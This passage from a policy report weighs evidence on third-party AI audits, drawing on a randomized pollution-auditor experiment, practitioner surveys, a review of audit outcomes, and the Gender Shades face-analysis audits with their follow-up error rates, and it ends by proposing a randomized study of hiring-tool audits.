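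For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying auditors.

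An AI regulator could copy the design by charging developers a levy and assigning an auditor to each. The main difficulty is that AI audits are harder to recheck than pollution audits, where inspectors can measure the particles from a chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously hard to construct. Rechecking would work best for narrow results such as impact ratios, which a second auditor can recalculate from the same records.

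interface, a European think tank, instead wants the EU's AI Office and member states to support outside assessors through grants and competitions. That would help new firms to start, and an auditor with a grant could afford to lose a client. But governments can cut grants, and money doesn't help an auditor whom a developer refuses to let in. In NTIA's *AI System Evaluations*, a comment from Mozilla treats the right incentives, independence and access as joint conditions for trusting an audit.

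### What auditors report about their work

Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in the field and interviewed ten of its leaders for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They recommended mandatory audits, accreditation for auditors and direct involvement of the people a system is most likely to harm. Victor Ojewale and colleagues later interviewed 35 practitioners and examined hundreds of audit tools. Many of the tools helped auditors set standards or evaluate a system, but often did little to help hold anyone accountable afterwards. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in New York City's hiring audits and found wide disagreement over who counted as a legitimate auditor.

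Interviews like these are a good way to find obstacles, such as providers that won't share data, but they can't establish whether audits reduce harm. The people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't, and auditors have a stake in believing their work is useful.

Birhane and colleagues looked at what happened after audits by academics, journalists, regulators, law firms, consultants and civil society groups. Only some led to accountability, and the outcome depended on the institutional setting as well as the method. A precise measurement of bias in the ranking tool may change nothing if published only in an academic journal, while a cruder one might lead to a repair if a regulator or a large customer demands that the tool be fixed. But the review can't show that any one feature of an audit caused the result. Journalists, for instance, may pick targets already in trouble.

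### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The clearest case of companies improving after an audit is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru. Gender Shades tested how accurately three commercial products identified gender in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and it named the companies that made them. Error rates were below 1% for lighter-skinned men in all three products, but ranged from 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women.

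Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study hadn't covered. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First test, 2017 | Second test, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and all three did better than the two newcomers. Given the timing, publicity probably contributed. Microsoft and IBM had also announced improvements for darker-skinned faces within months of the first study.

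But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their errors might also have fallen, from an even higher level. The comparison also covers only five companies, none chosen at random, and can't separate the effect of the audit from other differences between them. Because both tests used the same photographs, some of the gain might not carry over to other faces.

The follow-up also could not show whether anyone was better off, and more accurate software can make surveillance more effective. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, while Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to US police. Campaigners had used the audits to argue for such limits, but the companies acted just weeks after the police killing of George Floyd set off mass protests. In 2022 Microsoft said it would stop offering gender classification in its face software.

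Famous audits are a poor guide to the average audit because people remember the ones that worked. A regulator could get better evidence by measuring the selection rates of a large group of hiring tools, auditing a random half of them in the first year, and then measuring them all again. If 40% of the unaudited tools and 20% of the audited ones still had an impact ratio below 0.8 after a year, a study with about 80 tools in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
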